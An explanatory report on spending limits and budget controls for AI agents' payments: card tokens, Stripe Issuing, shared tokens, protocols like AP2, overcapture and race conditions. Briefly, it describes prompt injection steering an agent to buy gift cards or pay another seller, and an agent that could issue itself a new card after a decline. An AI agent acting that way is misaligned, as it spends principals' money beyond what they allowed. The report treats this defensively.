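# Spending limits and budget controls in payment systems for AI agents

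## What is a spending limit for an AI agent, and why do payment companies offer one?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as searching websites, filling in forms, calling other software and, increasingly, making payments. A spending limit is any rule that restricts those payments. It can cap a single payment or the total over a week, or restrict which shops the agent may buy from and at what hours. Since 2024, card networks, payment processors and cryptocurrency companies have offered ways for agents to pay, most of which include spending limits.

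Suppose a person asks an agent to buy headphones for under $150. That person is the principal, the one the agent pays on behalf of. The agent compares shops, chooses a $139 pair and goes to the checkout. The next step depends on which payment method the agent has.

### From the agent to the bank

To pay by card, the agent gives the shop a card credential, and the shop's payment processor sends a request for $139 to a card network such as Visa or Mastercard. The network passes the request to the issuer, the bank or company that provides the card. The issuer checks the available credit and the risk of fraud, then approves or declines the request within seconds. Approval, called authorisation, reserves $139 of the principal's credit but doesn't move any money. The shop collects the payment later, often when it ships the goods. This step is called capture, and the amount may differ from the one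 authorised because an item was out of stock or delivery cost more than estimated. Settlement, which moves the money from the issuer to the shop's bank, usually takes one to three business days, according to *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026). A limit that the network or issuer applies at authorisation can therefore stop a payment before any money moves, but it applies only to the amount the shop requests at that moment.

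In the programmes that the card networks have built for agents, the agent never holds the card number. Tokenisation replaces it with a substitute number, the token, which the network converts back to the real number on the way to the issuing bank. Mark Nelsen of Visa described the sequence to the payments trade publication PYMNTS in *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*. The cardholder registers a card, and Visa confirms who they are with a passkey, a login key on their own device. Visa then places a token with the agent and loads the cardholder's instruction (say, a $500 ceiling on a hotel) into its network. When the agent tries to pay, Visa compares the request with the instruction and forwards it to the issuing bank only if the two match. Under that hotel instruction, a request for $180 headphones would fail before it reached the bank. Nelsen was speaking on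 the eve of the launch, so his description of the design is not evidence of how it performs.

The other main way for an agent to pay is with a stablecoin, a digital token on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) whose maker promises to keep it worth a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. The agent pays from an agent wallet by signing a transfer with a secret key, and the seller has the money once the ledger records the transfer. There is no separate capture, and no issuer approves each purchase. The wallet or the company that holds its key must therefore enforce any limit, unless the principal limits spending by keeping very little money in the wallet.

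Cards work well enough for buying headphones but badly for tiny payments, and agents may make many of those, for instance to buy data one request at a time. Jin and colleagues cite the standard rate that the payment processor Stripe charges US merchants online, 2.9% plus 30 cents. The fee on a $139 purchase is $4.33. On a payment of 5.5 cents, the mean they measured in one stablecoin system, the fee would be more than five times the price.

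### Why an ordinary card number is a poor fit

If the principal pastes a card number into the agent's instructions with the words "under $150", the limit exists only as text, which a language model may or may not follow. Stripe warns in its developer guide, *Adding payments to your LLM agentic workflows*, that agents' behaviour is non-deterministic, meaning that the same request can lead to different actions. The card number works at almost any shop, up to the whole credit line, for years, and an agent that types it into the wrong form gives someone else that access. The issuer has no sure way to tell the agent's purchases from the principal's own, and stopping the agent means cancelling the card along with every subscription charged to it.

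In early 2025, agents mostly avoided this problem by leaving payment to the user. BGR's *AI Agents Like ChatGPT Will Soon Shop For You* reported that OpenAI's Operator could browse the web and find a product, but then asked the user to enter the payment details.

A delegated credential is a card number, token or key that lets an agent pay from its principal's funds within stated limits. In an example from Stripe, a user asks for a flight under $500, the agent finds seats at $250 and $300, and the user picks one. The software then creates a single-use virtual card with a lifetime limit equal to the price of the chosen seat, $300 in the sample code. If the agent later tried to book a $450 seat, the issuer would decline the payment, even though the price is under the user's original $500 limit.

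### The basic limits and the errors they contain

Most products for agents combine a few simple rules. Applied to the headphones, they look like this:

| Limit | Rule for the headphones | What still gets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transaction ceiling | No single payment above $150 | Two payments of $139 |
| Budget | No more than $150 in total for this task | One bad purchase at $149 |
| Merchant restriction | Only these shops, or only electronics shops | The wrong item from a permitted shop |
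| Expiry | The credential stops working after 24 hours | Anything within the 24 hours |
| Revocation | The principal or the issuer cancels the credential | Whatever the agent paid before someone noticed |

These rules are worst at handling wrong purchases. If the agent buys the wrong $140 microphone from a permitted shop, every rule in the table allows the payment, and the principal is protected only from losing more than $150. The usual remedy is to have the person approve some purchases. PYMNTS reported that Visa's users can require the agent to ask for approval above a certain sum or before it buys from an unfamiliar seller. This is less strict than a hard cap, which blocks any payment over the limit without exception.

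A ceiling on each payment is a weak rule for software that retries unless there is also a budget for total spending. Suppose a shop's page times out after a payment goes through, and the agent pays again because it finds no confirmation. A $150 ceiling would allow both payments, but a $150 budget would block the second if it took the total over $150.

If a thief copies the credential, the merchant restriction and the expiry provide most of the protection, because the thief can use it only at a handful of shops for a day. If somebody notices the theft, revoking the credential prevents any further use.

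The last error is specific to agents. A language model reads web pages as text and may follow an instruction planted in one, such as to buy gift cards or pay a different seller. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the spending limit is only written in the agent's own instructions, the planted instruction can override it. A limit applied by the issuer is safer because the issuer decides based on the amount, the merchant and the state of the account, and never receives the planted text. This protection works only if the agent cannot raise its own limit, and it does not prevent a planted instruction from steering the agent to a bad product at a permitted shop.

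### Why payment companies offer limits

A spending limit lets the principal approve an agent's payments once, in advance, up to a set amount. An agent saves little work if the principal has to approve every payment, but few people will let it spend their money without any approval.

It is hard to say how many people would let an AI agent buy things for them, because surveys disagree widely. Visa and the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 2,000 US consumers in January and February 2026. According to The Paypers' *Visa B2AI report*, 38% were comfortable with AI completing a purchase autonomously, and 60% would not let an agent spend any amount without prior approval. The research company Gartner asked 322 consumers in January 2026 about AI making the purchase decision. IT-Online's *Consumers want AI to help with shopping, not make purchase decisions* (2026) reports that support reached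 11% in the most favourable product categories. PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* puts the share who would let an agent buy on its own at 6%. A survey by the advertising agency Croud found that 69% would let AI buy something without approving the transaction, but ConsumerAffairs' *Survey shows most Americans would trust AI to shop for them* notes that Croud's press release gave neither detailed dates nor a margin of error.

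The survey results vary partly because the questions differ. People can more easily agree to let an agent buy "something" than to let it decide what to buy. The 60% in Visa's survey probably deserves the most weight, since Visa published a sample size and a margin of error and had a strong commercial reason to want a smaller number.

Limits also serve the other parties to a payment. In *Find and Buy with AI* (2025), Visa's launch announcement for its programme, product chief Jack Forestell said that banks and sellers, as well as users, would have to trust agents with payments. A recorded limit gives them something to check a disputed purchase against. They will need it because the public has firm views on who should pay in a dispute. The Paypers' *SEON survey on consumer trust in AI agents* reported an October 2026 survey by SEON, a fraud-prevention company. Of the 885 respondents with an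 opinion, 65% held the company behind the agent responsible for a fraudulent transaction, and 10% held their bank or card provider responsible. The same respondents said human support (50%) and the ability to reverse mistakes (42%) would most raise their trust. So limits may be necessary for adoption but not what people most want.

Payment companies also have a commercial motive. Agents could come to pay largely in stablecoins, outside the card networks. Forestell said in Visa (2026) that the company was working to make cards the best way to pay from a command line, the text window in which many developers run their agents.

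### Launches from 2024 to 2026

The earliest products came from start-ups and developer teams. Skyfire, a company founded by two former executives of the cryptocurrency firm Ripple, launched a payment network for agents on 21 August 2024. Its press release, reproduced in Financial IT's *Introducing Skyfire* (2024), already described budgets for single transactions, separate tasks and ongoing campaigns, with funding from a bank account or in stablecoins. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase followed on 8 November. Coinbase's *Introducing AgentKit* (2024) described a toolkit that let agents transfer and trade tokens, under the slogan "Every AI Agent Deserves a Wallet", but listed no spending limit. Stripe released its toolkit on 14 November, as Crowdfund Insider (2024) reported.

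On 29 April 2025, Mastercard (2025) announced Agent Pay, which uses tokens for agents and requires agents to be registered. It promised that consumers would control what an agent may buy. The next day, Visa announced Intelligent Commerce, which includes spending limits that the consumer sets. By 10 September, Mastercard (2025) was promising to bring agentic commerce, the industry's term for purchases that agents make, to all US cardholders before the holiday season.

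That autumn the effort shifted to open protocols, published rules that any company can build on. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol on 16 September 2025. It relies on mandates, digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy or pay. On 29 September, OpenAI and Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which covers carts and checkout. Coinbase's x402 spread in the same months. It lets a web server answer a request with a price, which the agent then pays in stablecoins. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), a security study of x402, also lists a protocol from Visa and one from Stripe and Tempo Labs.

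In 2026 the products moved towards businesses and payments between machines. Coinbase introduced Agentic Wallets on 11 February. Agents can use them to earn and trade as well as spend, according to Financial IT's *Coinbase Unveils ‘Agentic Wallets’ to Power Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). A limit on outgoing payments does not restrict what an agent earns. Stripe opened Link, its consumer wallet, to agents and promised that they would never see the real payment details. Mastercard (2026) announced a version of Agent Pay for rapid small payments between machines on 10 June. Financial-technology companies also introduced corporate cards that agents use to buy supplies, book travel and pay vendors, subject to spending limits, merchant restrictions and approval policies, according to PYMNTS. But fewer than one in three finance chiefs told PYMNTS's researchers that they would let AI reallocate budgets.

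### How much agents pay in practice

Most of the available figures for cards measure reach rather than use, and launch dates do not measure use either. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October 2026 and expected the number to double in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). After the same earnings call, Hobart-Williams (2026) reported in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* that purchases between businesses showed promise but AI-driven commerce overall remained low. Merchants cannot supply the missing data on use, because none of those in the study PYMNTS described could fully connect visits from AI tools to completed purchases.

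Some large figures for AI shopping and payments don't measure how much agents spend on their own. PYMNTS's *From Prompt to Purchase* reports that AI shoppers spent an average of $1,039 over three months, but this includes anything they bought with AI's help, and about 60% of them completed their latest such purchase on Amazon. In China, Alipay had announced by May 2026 that its AI payment service handled more than 120 million transactions in one week. This is the company's own count, and it doesn't show how many of those payments a person confirmed.

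The best measurement concerns x402, because its payments sit on public ledgers. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, counted 136.7 million payments on Base, the blockchain that carries most of them, between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026. Together they were worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. The researchers then asked whether the money ever reached anyone independent of the payer. They traced which account had funded each wallet, grouped wallets that shared a funder or a telltale address pattern, and followed the money out:

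| Where the payment went | Share of payments | Share of value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Back to the same wallet, or round a closed loop | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To another wallet in the same linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| To a party outside any group they could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

Three wallets alone sent themselves about 27 million payments in a campaign that ended on 28 November 2025. Such traffic is cheap to produce because the intermediaries that relay x402 payments also cover the network fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for the entire count came to about $355,583.

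The middle row is hard to interpret because a company that keeps wallets for many customers' agents may fund them all from one account, which from outside would look much like an operator trading with itself. Ling and colleagues therefore give a range. At least $187,861 demonstrably reached a service in x402's public catalogue, and at most $20.3 million, or about $72,000 a day, went to independent parties of any sort.

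Later data do not change this conclusion much. In data collected in August 2026, Jin and colleagues found 11.64 million x402 payments on Base over 30 days, worth $639,049 in total. They call this an active payment market, but they matched payer, recipient and amount without testing whether one party controlled both wallets. Their total is therefore better read as an upper limit on independent trade, roughly $21,000 a day. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* found that monthly volume peaked in late 2025 and then fell, and the self-payment campaign that November may account for some of the peak.

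## How do limits on agent cards and card tokens work, and how exact are they?

Stripe Issuing runs card programmes for other businesses, and in 2026 Stripe launched a version for AI agents. A business can create card numbers through software, give them to agents and decide in advance what each card may pay for. The business is the principal, and Stripe acts as the issuer. Stripe's documentation is detailed enough to trace a spending limit from when the business sets it until the shop collects its money, but it describes only the design and gives no figures on how often agents reach or exceed their limits.

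### Setting up a card for an agent

Stripe's *Issuing for agents* describes giving each agent its own virtual card, which is a card number with no physical card. The business can then see which agent made each payment and can stop one agent without stopping the rest. It can also attach notes to the card, such as the agent's name, the customer order it is working on and the supplier it should buy from.

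The business next chooses which kinds of merchant may charge the card. Every merchant that accepts cards has a category code, and Stripe gives the example of a travel-booking agent whose card works only at airlines and hotels. The code describes the seller rather than the goods, so a card limited to electronics shops would let an agent buy $139 headphones or a $139 gift card from the same shop. Stripe's *Issuing spending controls* also lists a control that blocks individual merchants, but it is in private preview, so customers have to request access.

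Stripe's sample code gives a card a budget of $1,000 a month and limits each transaction to $100. Budgets can also be daily or weekly, and they can cover a single category, such as $40 a week at fast-food restaurants. A limit on one category doesn't restrict the agent's spending in others. The business can set a limit on a single card or on the cardholder, the person or company to whom several cards belong. A cardholder limit applies to the combined spending on all of those cards. Where two limits overlap, the lower one applies. Replacing a card does not reset its budget, because Stripe carries the limit over to the new card.

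Periods measured in days start at midnight UTC. An agent with a $500 daily budget could spend $500 at 23:59 UTC and another $500 at 00:01 without exceeding its limit. In New York, the budget resets in the early evening, which may surprise a business that expects it to follow office hours.

Stripe gives a new card a default limit of $500 a day if the business has set no spending limit, and it blocks any single authorisation above $10,000. A business can ask Stripe's support staff to disable both, so an agent's card can end up with no limits at all. A business can also lose the daily default by accident, because setting any spending limit replaces it. For example, a business that sets only a $100 limit per transaction seems to leave the card with no daily limit.

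The business can change or remove the limits at any time through the same API that creates the cards, so controlling access to that API matters as much as setting the limits. Stripe lets a business connect an agent to the tools that create cardholders and cards, if the business's account has access to them. An agent with those tools could respond to a declined payment by issuing itself a new card. A limit on the cardholder would still cover the new card, unless the agent also created a new cardholder.

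### What happens when the agent tries to pay

The payment request reaches Stripe through the card network. According to Stripe's *Issuing authorizations*, Stripe first checks whether the business has enough money in its Issuing balance (the account that funds its cards), whether the card is active, and whether the spending limits allow the payment. Stripe declines the payment if any check fails. Otherwise, it can let the business decide whether to approve the payment.

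The business runs a server that approves or declines each authorisation request. The request contains the amount, the merchant's name, category and city, and the notes attached to the card. The server can apply rules that Stripe's standard settings don't support. For example, it can decline a request from any supplier other than the one named in the notes. It can also compare a $99 charge with the price in the customer's order, detect that an agent has tried to pay eight times in a minute, or use the fraud score that Stripe calculates for each authorisation.

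The business's server has two seconds to approve or decline a purchase. That is too short for a person to review it, so if the business wants human review, the server must decline and let the agent try again after approval. If the server misses the deadline, Stripe approves or declines according to the business's timeout settings. Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations* also describes a fallback called Autopilot, which decides using rules agreed in advance.

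If a business never sets up a server, Stripe automatically approves every payment that passes its own checks. Stripe does the same when the server is slow or down if the business chose "approve" in its timeout settings. Rules on the server can therefore act as a hard cap only if a timeout leads to a decline.

Some businesses have their own block of card numbers and have left instructions for the card network to follow when an outage at Stripe prevents it from reaching Stripe. The network may then approve a payment that Stripe declined. Stripe tells its customers to treat the payment as approved, and the merchant may collect the money even though Stripe has not set any aside.

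After a normal approval, Stripe deducts the amount from the Issuing balance and holds it until the merchant captures or cancels the payment, or until the authorisation expires. The budget counts both authorised and captured payments. If an agent reserves a $300 hotel room on an unused $1,000 budget, it has $700 left, even if the hotel collects the money weeks later.

### Tokens for a single seller

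Stripe also offers the Shared Payment Token, a delegated credential that works at only one seller, whereas a card number works at every seller its restrictions allow. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* explains that the seller receives this token in place of the card number. The company that runs the agent creates the token after the buyer chooses a payment method, and specifies the seller, the currency and a maximum amount equal to the purchase total. The company can revoke the token at any time, after which the seller cannot start a payment with it.

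A token's expiry time is optional. The sample token in Stripe's *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken* covers up to $10 and expires after exactly 24 hours. For the headphones, the token would cover $139 at one shop until the next day.

A token's maximum limits how much the seller can capture, whereas Stripe's card limits act only at authorisation, which comes earlier in the payment. Stripe tracks the amount captured and deactivates the token when the total reaches the maximum. Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* labels this state "consumed". A shop with a $139 token should therefore not be able to collect $150 on it.

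Stripe can probably enforce this because it usually processes the payment for the seller, so the capture passes through Stripe before it reaches the card network. With an agent card, the capture may come from any processor, under the network's rules.

*Stripe shared payment tokens*, a guide from the billing-software company Orb, describes recurring tokens that a seller can charge several times within the token's maximum, so each one works as a small budget with that seller. An agent can also fund a token from its Stripe card. The card's budget then applies at authorisation and the token's maximum at capture.

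### The Agentic Commerce Protocol's allowance

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol uses the same idea and calls the set of limits an allowance. According to the protocol's *Delegate payment*, every allowance must state a maximum amount, a currency, one merchant, one checkout session, an expiry time and a reason. The only accepted value for the reason is "one_time".

OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* sets out how the allowance travels:

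1. The buyer saves a card in ChatGPT and checks out.
2. OpenAI sends the card details and the allowance to the seller's payment processor.
3. The processor returns a token that works only within the allowance.
4. OpenAI passes the token to the seller, who charges it like any other payment.

The seller and its processor then handle settlement and refunds. Stripe's Shared Payment Token was the first product to fit this specification.

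An allowance caps the amount of one checkout at one shop. It doesn't track the agent's total spending across shops, so if the user wants a $150 budget for the whole task, OpenAI or the card's issuer has to track the total.

The protocol lets a token request carry a unique key, so that an agent retrying the same request doesn't create a second token. But the key is optional, and a new checkout session for the same headphones would be a new request.

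The seller's processor usually enforces the limit, but OpenAI also lets the largest merchants connect directly if they store card details themselves. Such a merchant receives the card details and the instruction to charge no more than $139 in the same message, and has to enforce the limit itself. OpenAI prefers to send a network token but will fall back on the ordinary card number, which has no $139 limit built into it. In that case, the buyer has to rely on the merchant to respect the limit, and can dispute the charge if it doesn't.

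OpenAI built the specification for ChatGPT's Instant Checkout, which it retired in March 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visa lets ChatGPT spend your money, promising new guardrails for AI shopping*. The feature was prone to errors, and merchants objected to its fee of 4% of each sale. The protocol's website still publishes the allowance rules, and Stripe has extended its tokens to work with Visa and Mastercard credentials and with the instalment lenders Klarna and Affirm. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* names Etsy and Urban Outfitters among the companies that use the tokens.

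### Who sets the limits at Visa and Mastercard

On 10 June, three months after Instant Checkout closed, Visa (2026) announced that its Intelligent Commerce programme would support payments across OpenAI's products. Users can link a Visa card to ChatGPT and let it buy from potentially any merchant that accepts Visa. At the launch event, Visa's Jack Forestell gave the example of buying wireless headphones for under $150.

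The user sets the limits in this system, including spending caps, merchant categories and required approvals (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Visa supplies the token, monitors for fraud and handles refunds and chargebacks (payments that the issuer reverses after a dispute). In Visa's original design, the network applies the user's limits before the issuing bank makes its own decision.

Visa expects people to approve most purchases themselves at first. In an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times, Forestell said that after a thousand approvals an agent might offer to stop checking. If many users accept, the spending cap will have to limit purchases that users now approve themselves. In that report, Visa only outlined the cap and did not specify whether it covers one purchase or a month of them, or whether Visa compares the captured amount with it.

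Mastercard's Agent Pay works along similar lines, and Mastercard planned to offer it first to customers of Citi and U.S. Bank.

Stripe can ask Mastercard or Visa for a token that matches the customer's stated intent and share it with the agent. The network then handles verification and authorisation, American Banker reports. The agent can use the token at many sellers, so any limit to a particular shop or amount has to come from the record of what the customer wanted. Mastercard designed Verifiable Intent, a format for signed mandates, to hold such a record.

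Consumers can also get Stripe's cards through Link, its wallet. The agent requests a one-time card or a Shared Payment Token, and the user must approve the request on a phone or computer before the agent receives either. In *Giving agents the ability to pay*, Hill described user-set limits and purchases without separate approval as plans for later. At launch, then, an agent's total spending through Link depended on which requests the user approved.

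| System | Who sets the limit | Who enforces it | When it applies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stripe Issuing for agents | The business, or a platform's customers | Stripe, then the business's own server | Authorisation |
| Shared Payment Token | The company that runs the agent | Stripe | Capture |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol allowance | OpenAI, from the checkout total | The seller's processor, or the seller | When the seller charges the token |
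| Visa Intelligent Commerce | The user | Visa, then the issuer | Authorisation |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | The user, by stating an intent | Mastercard, then the issuer | Authorisation |

### How a $1,000 budget can let $1,040 through

To apply a budget, Stripe adds up what the card has already spent. It does this on a best-effort basis and warns that a payment may take up to 30 seconds to appear in the total.

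For example, an agent might have spent $960 of the $1,000 monthly budget on the card from the sample code when it places two $40 orders with different shops, three seconds apart. Stripe approves the first order because it brings spending to exactly $1,000. When the second order arrives, the total Stripe checks may still be $960, in which case Stripe approves that order too, bringing spending to $1,040. If the agent had waited a minute between the orders, Stripe should have declined the second.

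A person rarely buys two things within 30 seconds. Software does so easily, for instance when an agent orders parts from 20 suppliers at once. Let *R* be the amount left in the budget, *c* the transaction ceiling and *n* the number of payments that arrive before the total changes. Each payment can be as large as the smaller of *R* and *c*, so the card can go over its budget by as much as

*n* × min(*R*, *c*) − *R*.

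If a card has $40 left, two simultaneous $40 payments can take it $40 over its limit, and 20 can take it $760 over. The possible excess is largest when the amount left equals the ceiling on each payment. With $100 left and a $100 ceiling, 20 simultaneous payments can take the card $1,900 over, almost two more months of budget. A $10 ceiling would limit the excess from 20 simultaneous payments to $190.

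These worst cases follow from the documented rules, and most totals will presumably update faster. In such cases, a transaction ceiling also limits the damage from each payment that gets past the budget.

### Captures above the authorised amount

The delay does not affect transaction ceilings, since Stripe can compare a single request with a ceiling without adding anything up. But a ceiling applies to the amount the shop requests, and the shop may collect more when it captures the payment. According to Stripe's *Issuing transactions*, spending limits, the business's server's decision and the card's status have no effect at capture, and the capture of an approved authorisation always succeeds. Most merchants capture within 24 hours, but hotels, airlines and car rental companies can take up to 31 days.

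Card networks allow some extra on purpose, because a restaurant doesn't know the tip in advance and a car may come back with an empty tank. The trade calls this overcapture. Stripe's *Capture more than the authorized amount on a payment* lists the current allowances for online payments:

| Network | Type of seller | Allowed above the authorised amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visa | Restaurants, bars, taxis, hairdressers, spas | 20% |
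| Visa | Car rental | 15% or $75, whichever is greater |
| Visa | Hotels, cruise lines and all other sellers | 15% |
| Mastercard | US restaurants, for cards issued in the US | 30% |
| American Express | Restaurants, bars | 30% (20% on debit and prepaid cards) |
| American Express | Taxis, hairdressers, spas | 20% |
| American Express | Hotels, vehicle rental, grocers, retail shops | 15% |
| Discover | Restaurants, bars, taxis, hairdressers, spas | 20% |
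| Discover | Hotels, car rental | 15% |

Suppose the agent buys the $139 headphones with a Visa card that has a $150 ceiling. The issuer approves $139, but the shop could capture 15% more, or $159.85. Car rental companies can exceed small approved amounts by a larger percentage. If an agent with a $100 ceiling reserved a car for $100, the company could collect $175.

An ordinary shop would have trouble justifying the $159.85. Stripe notes that some networks forbid overcapture when the seller should know the final price at authorisation, as a headphone seller usually would. Visa's allowances exclude merchants in the European Economic Area. In countries that require strong customer authentication, an extra identity check for online payments, a seller generally has to authenticate the highest amount it expects to charge. The risk therefore applies mostly to agents that book travel or order meals.

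Sources disagree about how far a restaurant's final charge to a Mastercard can exceed the authorized amount. Toast's *MasterCard*, a help page the restaurant-software company last updated in December 2025, gives 20% when the card isn't physically present, which would cover anything an agent orders online. On a $50 meal, that allows a final charge of $60, compared with $65 under the competing 30% figure. Someone setting a limit should probably assume the higher figure.

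Other issuers face the same rules. Airwallex's *Handle Overcaptures* tells customers that the company must honour captures within the networks' allowances, so a payment can exceed the card's limit, and that the wallet's balance can fall below zero.

A business can set a lower ceiling to leave room for the extra, but it will lose some purchases. To be sure of paying no more than $150 to a seller with a 15% allowance, it would have to set the ceiling at $130.43. The issuer would then decline the $139 headphones, which the business was willing to buy.

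Foreign purchases add a smaller error. Stripe converts the price at the network's daily rate when it places a hold on the money, and the amount in the card's own currency isn't final until capture.

Sellers can also charge more in a way that respects the limits. A hotel with authorisation for $100 can request another $20 for room service, and Stripe sends that request to the business's server like any other. If the server declines, the original $100 authorisation remains valid. However, the hotel decides whether to make the request, so the business cannot rely on being asked.

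### Making the limits tighter

A single-use card removes the problem of the delayed total. Under Stripe's *Issuing lifecycle controls*, a business can have a card canceled after a set number of payments, including just one. In the example of the two $40 orders, each order would need its own card with a $40 ceiling. The business counts the money when it creates the cards, before the agent can spend it, and would not create a second card if nothing was left in the budget. This works only if something other than the agent decides when to create a card. The ceiling is also essential, because canceling a card after one payment doesn't limit the size of that payment.

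Stripe's single-use cards stop working after any approved authorisation above $1. If a shop gets approval, drops the order and tries again, the agent will need a new card. Authorisations of $1 or less don't use up the card, because shops often make them to test a card and never capture the money. A single-use card allows only one of these tests at a time.

Even a single-use card can be charged twice, because a merchant can capture money without authorisation. This is called a force post, and network rules require the issuer to process it. In Stripe's example, a $15 payment uses up the card and Stripe cancels the card. A $5 force post then goes through, so the merchant has received $20 in total. The business has to dispute the second charge.

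Expiry dates don't stop all charges either. Stripe permits recurring charges on an expired card, so a business that wants to end an agent's subscriptions has to cancel the card or deactivate the cardholder.

A business that prefers one lasting card for each agent can keep its own running total on the server that answers Stripe's authorization requests. The server records the first $40 charge as soon as it approves it, so it can decline the second without waiting for Stripe's total to update. The business has to build and run this itself, and its timeout setting must be "decline".

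Keeping a low balance does part of the same job with no programming. If the Issuing balance is $40 when the two orders arrive, Stripe's $40 hold for the first reduces it to zero, and the second should fail for lack of funds. Stripe's documents mention the 30-second delay only for spending totals, but they don't guarantee that the balance updates instantly. One balance funds all the business's cards, so a busy agent can use up the money that another agent needs. Overcapture is also a reason to keep a larger balance. Airwallex advises customers whose cardholders often use restaurants, taxis or hotels to keep enough in the wallet to cover the extra, which gives agents more to spend.

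If a charge has already gone through, the business can dispute it and freeze the card to block new purchases. In the example in Stripe's guide, a merchant is authorised to collect $75 but collects $92, and the business disputes the $17 difference. It has 110 days from when the charge clears to submit the claim. The excess is almost 23% of the authorised amount, more than Visa allows any seller except a car rental company. A 10% excess that the network allows would presumably be harder to recover.

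PYMNTS's *Mastercard Adds Solutions for Embedded Finance and Virtual Card Controls* describes a feature that lets issuers apply a virtual card's limits later, during clearing, when the network passes the merchant's final charge to the issuer. The issuer can then block a payment that breaks the limits before any money moves. Mastercard says this helps reduce over-posting (charges above the authorised amount). In 2026 Mastercard added controls that let the issuer set baseline spending limits and validity periods when it creates the card number, so the choice need not be left entirely to the company using the card. Mastercard sells these features for business payments, but they suggest that card networks could offer consumers' agents a limit that still applies at capture, provided that restaurants and hotels accept more refused charges.

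## How does a signed mandate carry a budget?

A mandate puts the spending limit into a signed document that the agent carries, so a shop or payment company can check for itself what the principal allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard developed with Google, both work this way. By contrast, a limit on a card or token is kept in one company's records, and everyone else has to trust that company to apply it.

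To create a digital signature, the signer uses a secret private key to compute a short code from the document. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key produced the code and that nobody has altered the document since. Selective disclosure lets the holder of a signed document show only parts of it. Before signing, the signer replaces each item that may need hiding, such as the name of an approved shop, with a fingerprint computed from the item and a random number. An agent holding the document can later reveal one shop's name and random number, and the recipient recomputes the fingerprint and finds it in the signed text. The other shops stay hidden because the recipient can't test guesses at their names without their random numbers.

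### Separate mandates for the goods and the money

Under AP2, the checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers the money and goes to the credential provider, the company that supplies the means of payment, such as a digital wallet. The merchant's payment processor and the card network may also receive the payment mandate. Both mandates contain a fingerprint of the same cart, so a thief can't use a stolen payment mandate for a different cart.

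Either mandate can be open or closed. A closed mandate fixes one purchase, such as these headphones from this shop for $139. An open mandate sets constraints that a later purchase must meet and contains the public key of the one agent that may use it.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has two modes. With the human present, the principal looks at the finished cart and signs closed mandates for it. With the human absent, the principal signs open mandates and leaves the rest to the agent. Suppose the principal wants either of two headphone models as soon as the price drops below $150:

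1. The agent drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. A screen that runs on ordinary code, with no language model involved, shows them to the principal. The principal confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and that software signs.
2. The agent later finds one of the models at $139, and the shop sends a signed description of the cart.
3. The agent signs two closed mandates with its own key and attaches each to the matching open one.
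4. The credential provider checks the payment against the constraints and issues a payment token.
5. The shop checks the cart against the constraints on the goods and starts the payment. Its processor checks that the token belongs to this cart.
6. The processor and the shop return signed receipts.

AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model involved as a potential attacker and requires ordinary code to do all the checking. It recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows. In its sample purchase of $199 trainers under a $200 ceiling, the mandates last one hour.

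A merchant or credential provider that doesn't recognise a constraint must treat it as failed. It can then return an error called "unresolved_constraint", which may bring the principal back to approve the purchase in person.

### What the constraints require

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight constraints on payments. A checker can test most of them by looking at the mandates for a single purchase, but two depend on what the agent has already bought:

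| Constraint | Requirement | Can a checker test it from one purchase? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount range | The payment is no more than a maximum and, if the mandate sets one, no less than a minimum | Yes |
| Allowed payees | The payee is on the list | Yes |
| Allowed payment instruments | The card or account is on the list | Yes |
| Allowed payment initiation providers | The company that starts the payment for the user is on the list | Yes |
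| Execution date | The payment falls within a time window | Yes |
| Reference | The payment belongs to a particular open checkout mandate | Yes |
| Agent recurrence | Payments are far enough apart, and there are not too many of them | No, the checker needs their dates and number |
| Budget | All payments together stay within a maximum | No, the checker needs their sum |

The credential provider and the network, if the purchase involves one, must check all the constraints in a payment mandate. The merchant checks the constraints in the checkout mandate, which cover the permitted merchants and the items in the cart. The item constraint lists product identifiers, so the principal in the example has to approve two particular models rather than headphones in general.

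The current version of AP2 is unclear about units, which could lead to expensive mistakes. It defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, and its sample purchase writes the $200 ceiling as 20000. But the short example beside the definition gives a maximum of 100.50. The budget constraint has no stated unit, and its example is 1000.00. If one company wrote a $200 budget as 20000 and another read the figure as dollars, the agent would have $20,000 to spend. Google has donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, whose working groups will continue the standard and could presumably settle this quickly.

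### The three layers of Verifiable Intent

Mastercard announced Verifiable Intent on 5 March 2026. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, described it as aligned with AP2 and said that Mastercard would build it into Agent Pay in the coming months. It remains a draft, version 0.1. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) sets out a chain of up to three signed layers, each of which names the key that must sign the next:

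| Layer | Who signs | Main contents | Approximate lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The credential provider | The user's identity, the card's last four digits and the public key of the user's device | 1 year |
| 2, user confirms the purchase | The user's device | The final cart and payment | 15 minutes |
| 2, agent buys alone | The user's device | Constraints and the agent's public key | 24 hours to 30 days |
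| 3, only if the agent buys alone | The agent | The final payment, for the network, and the final cart, for the merchant | 5 minutes |

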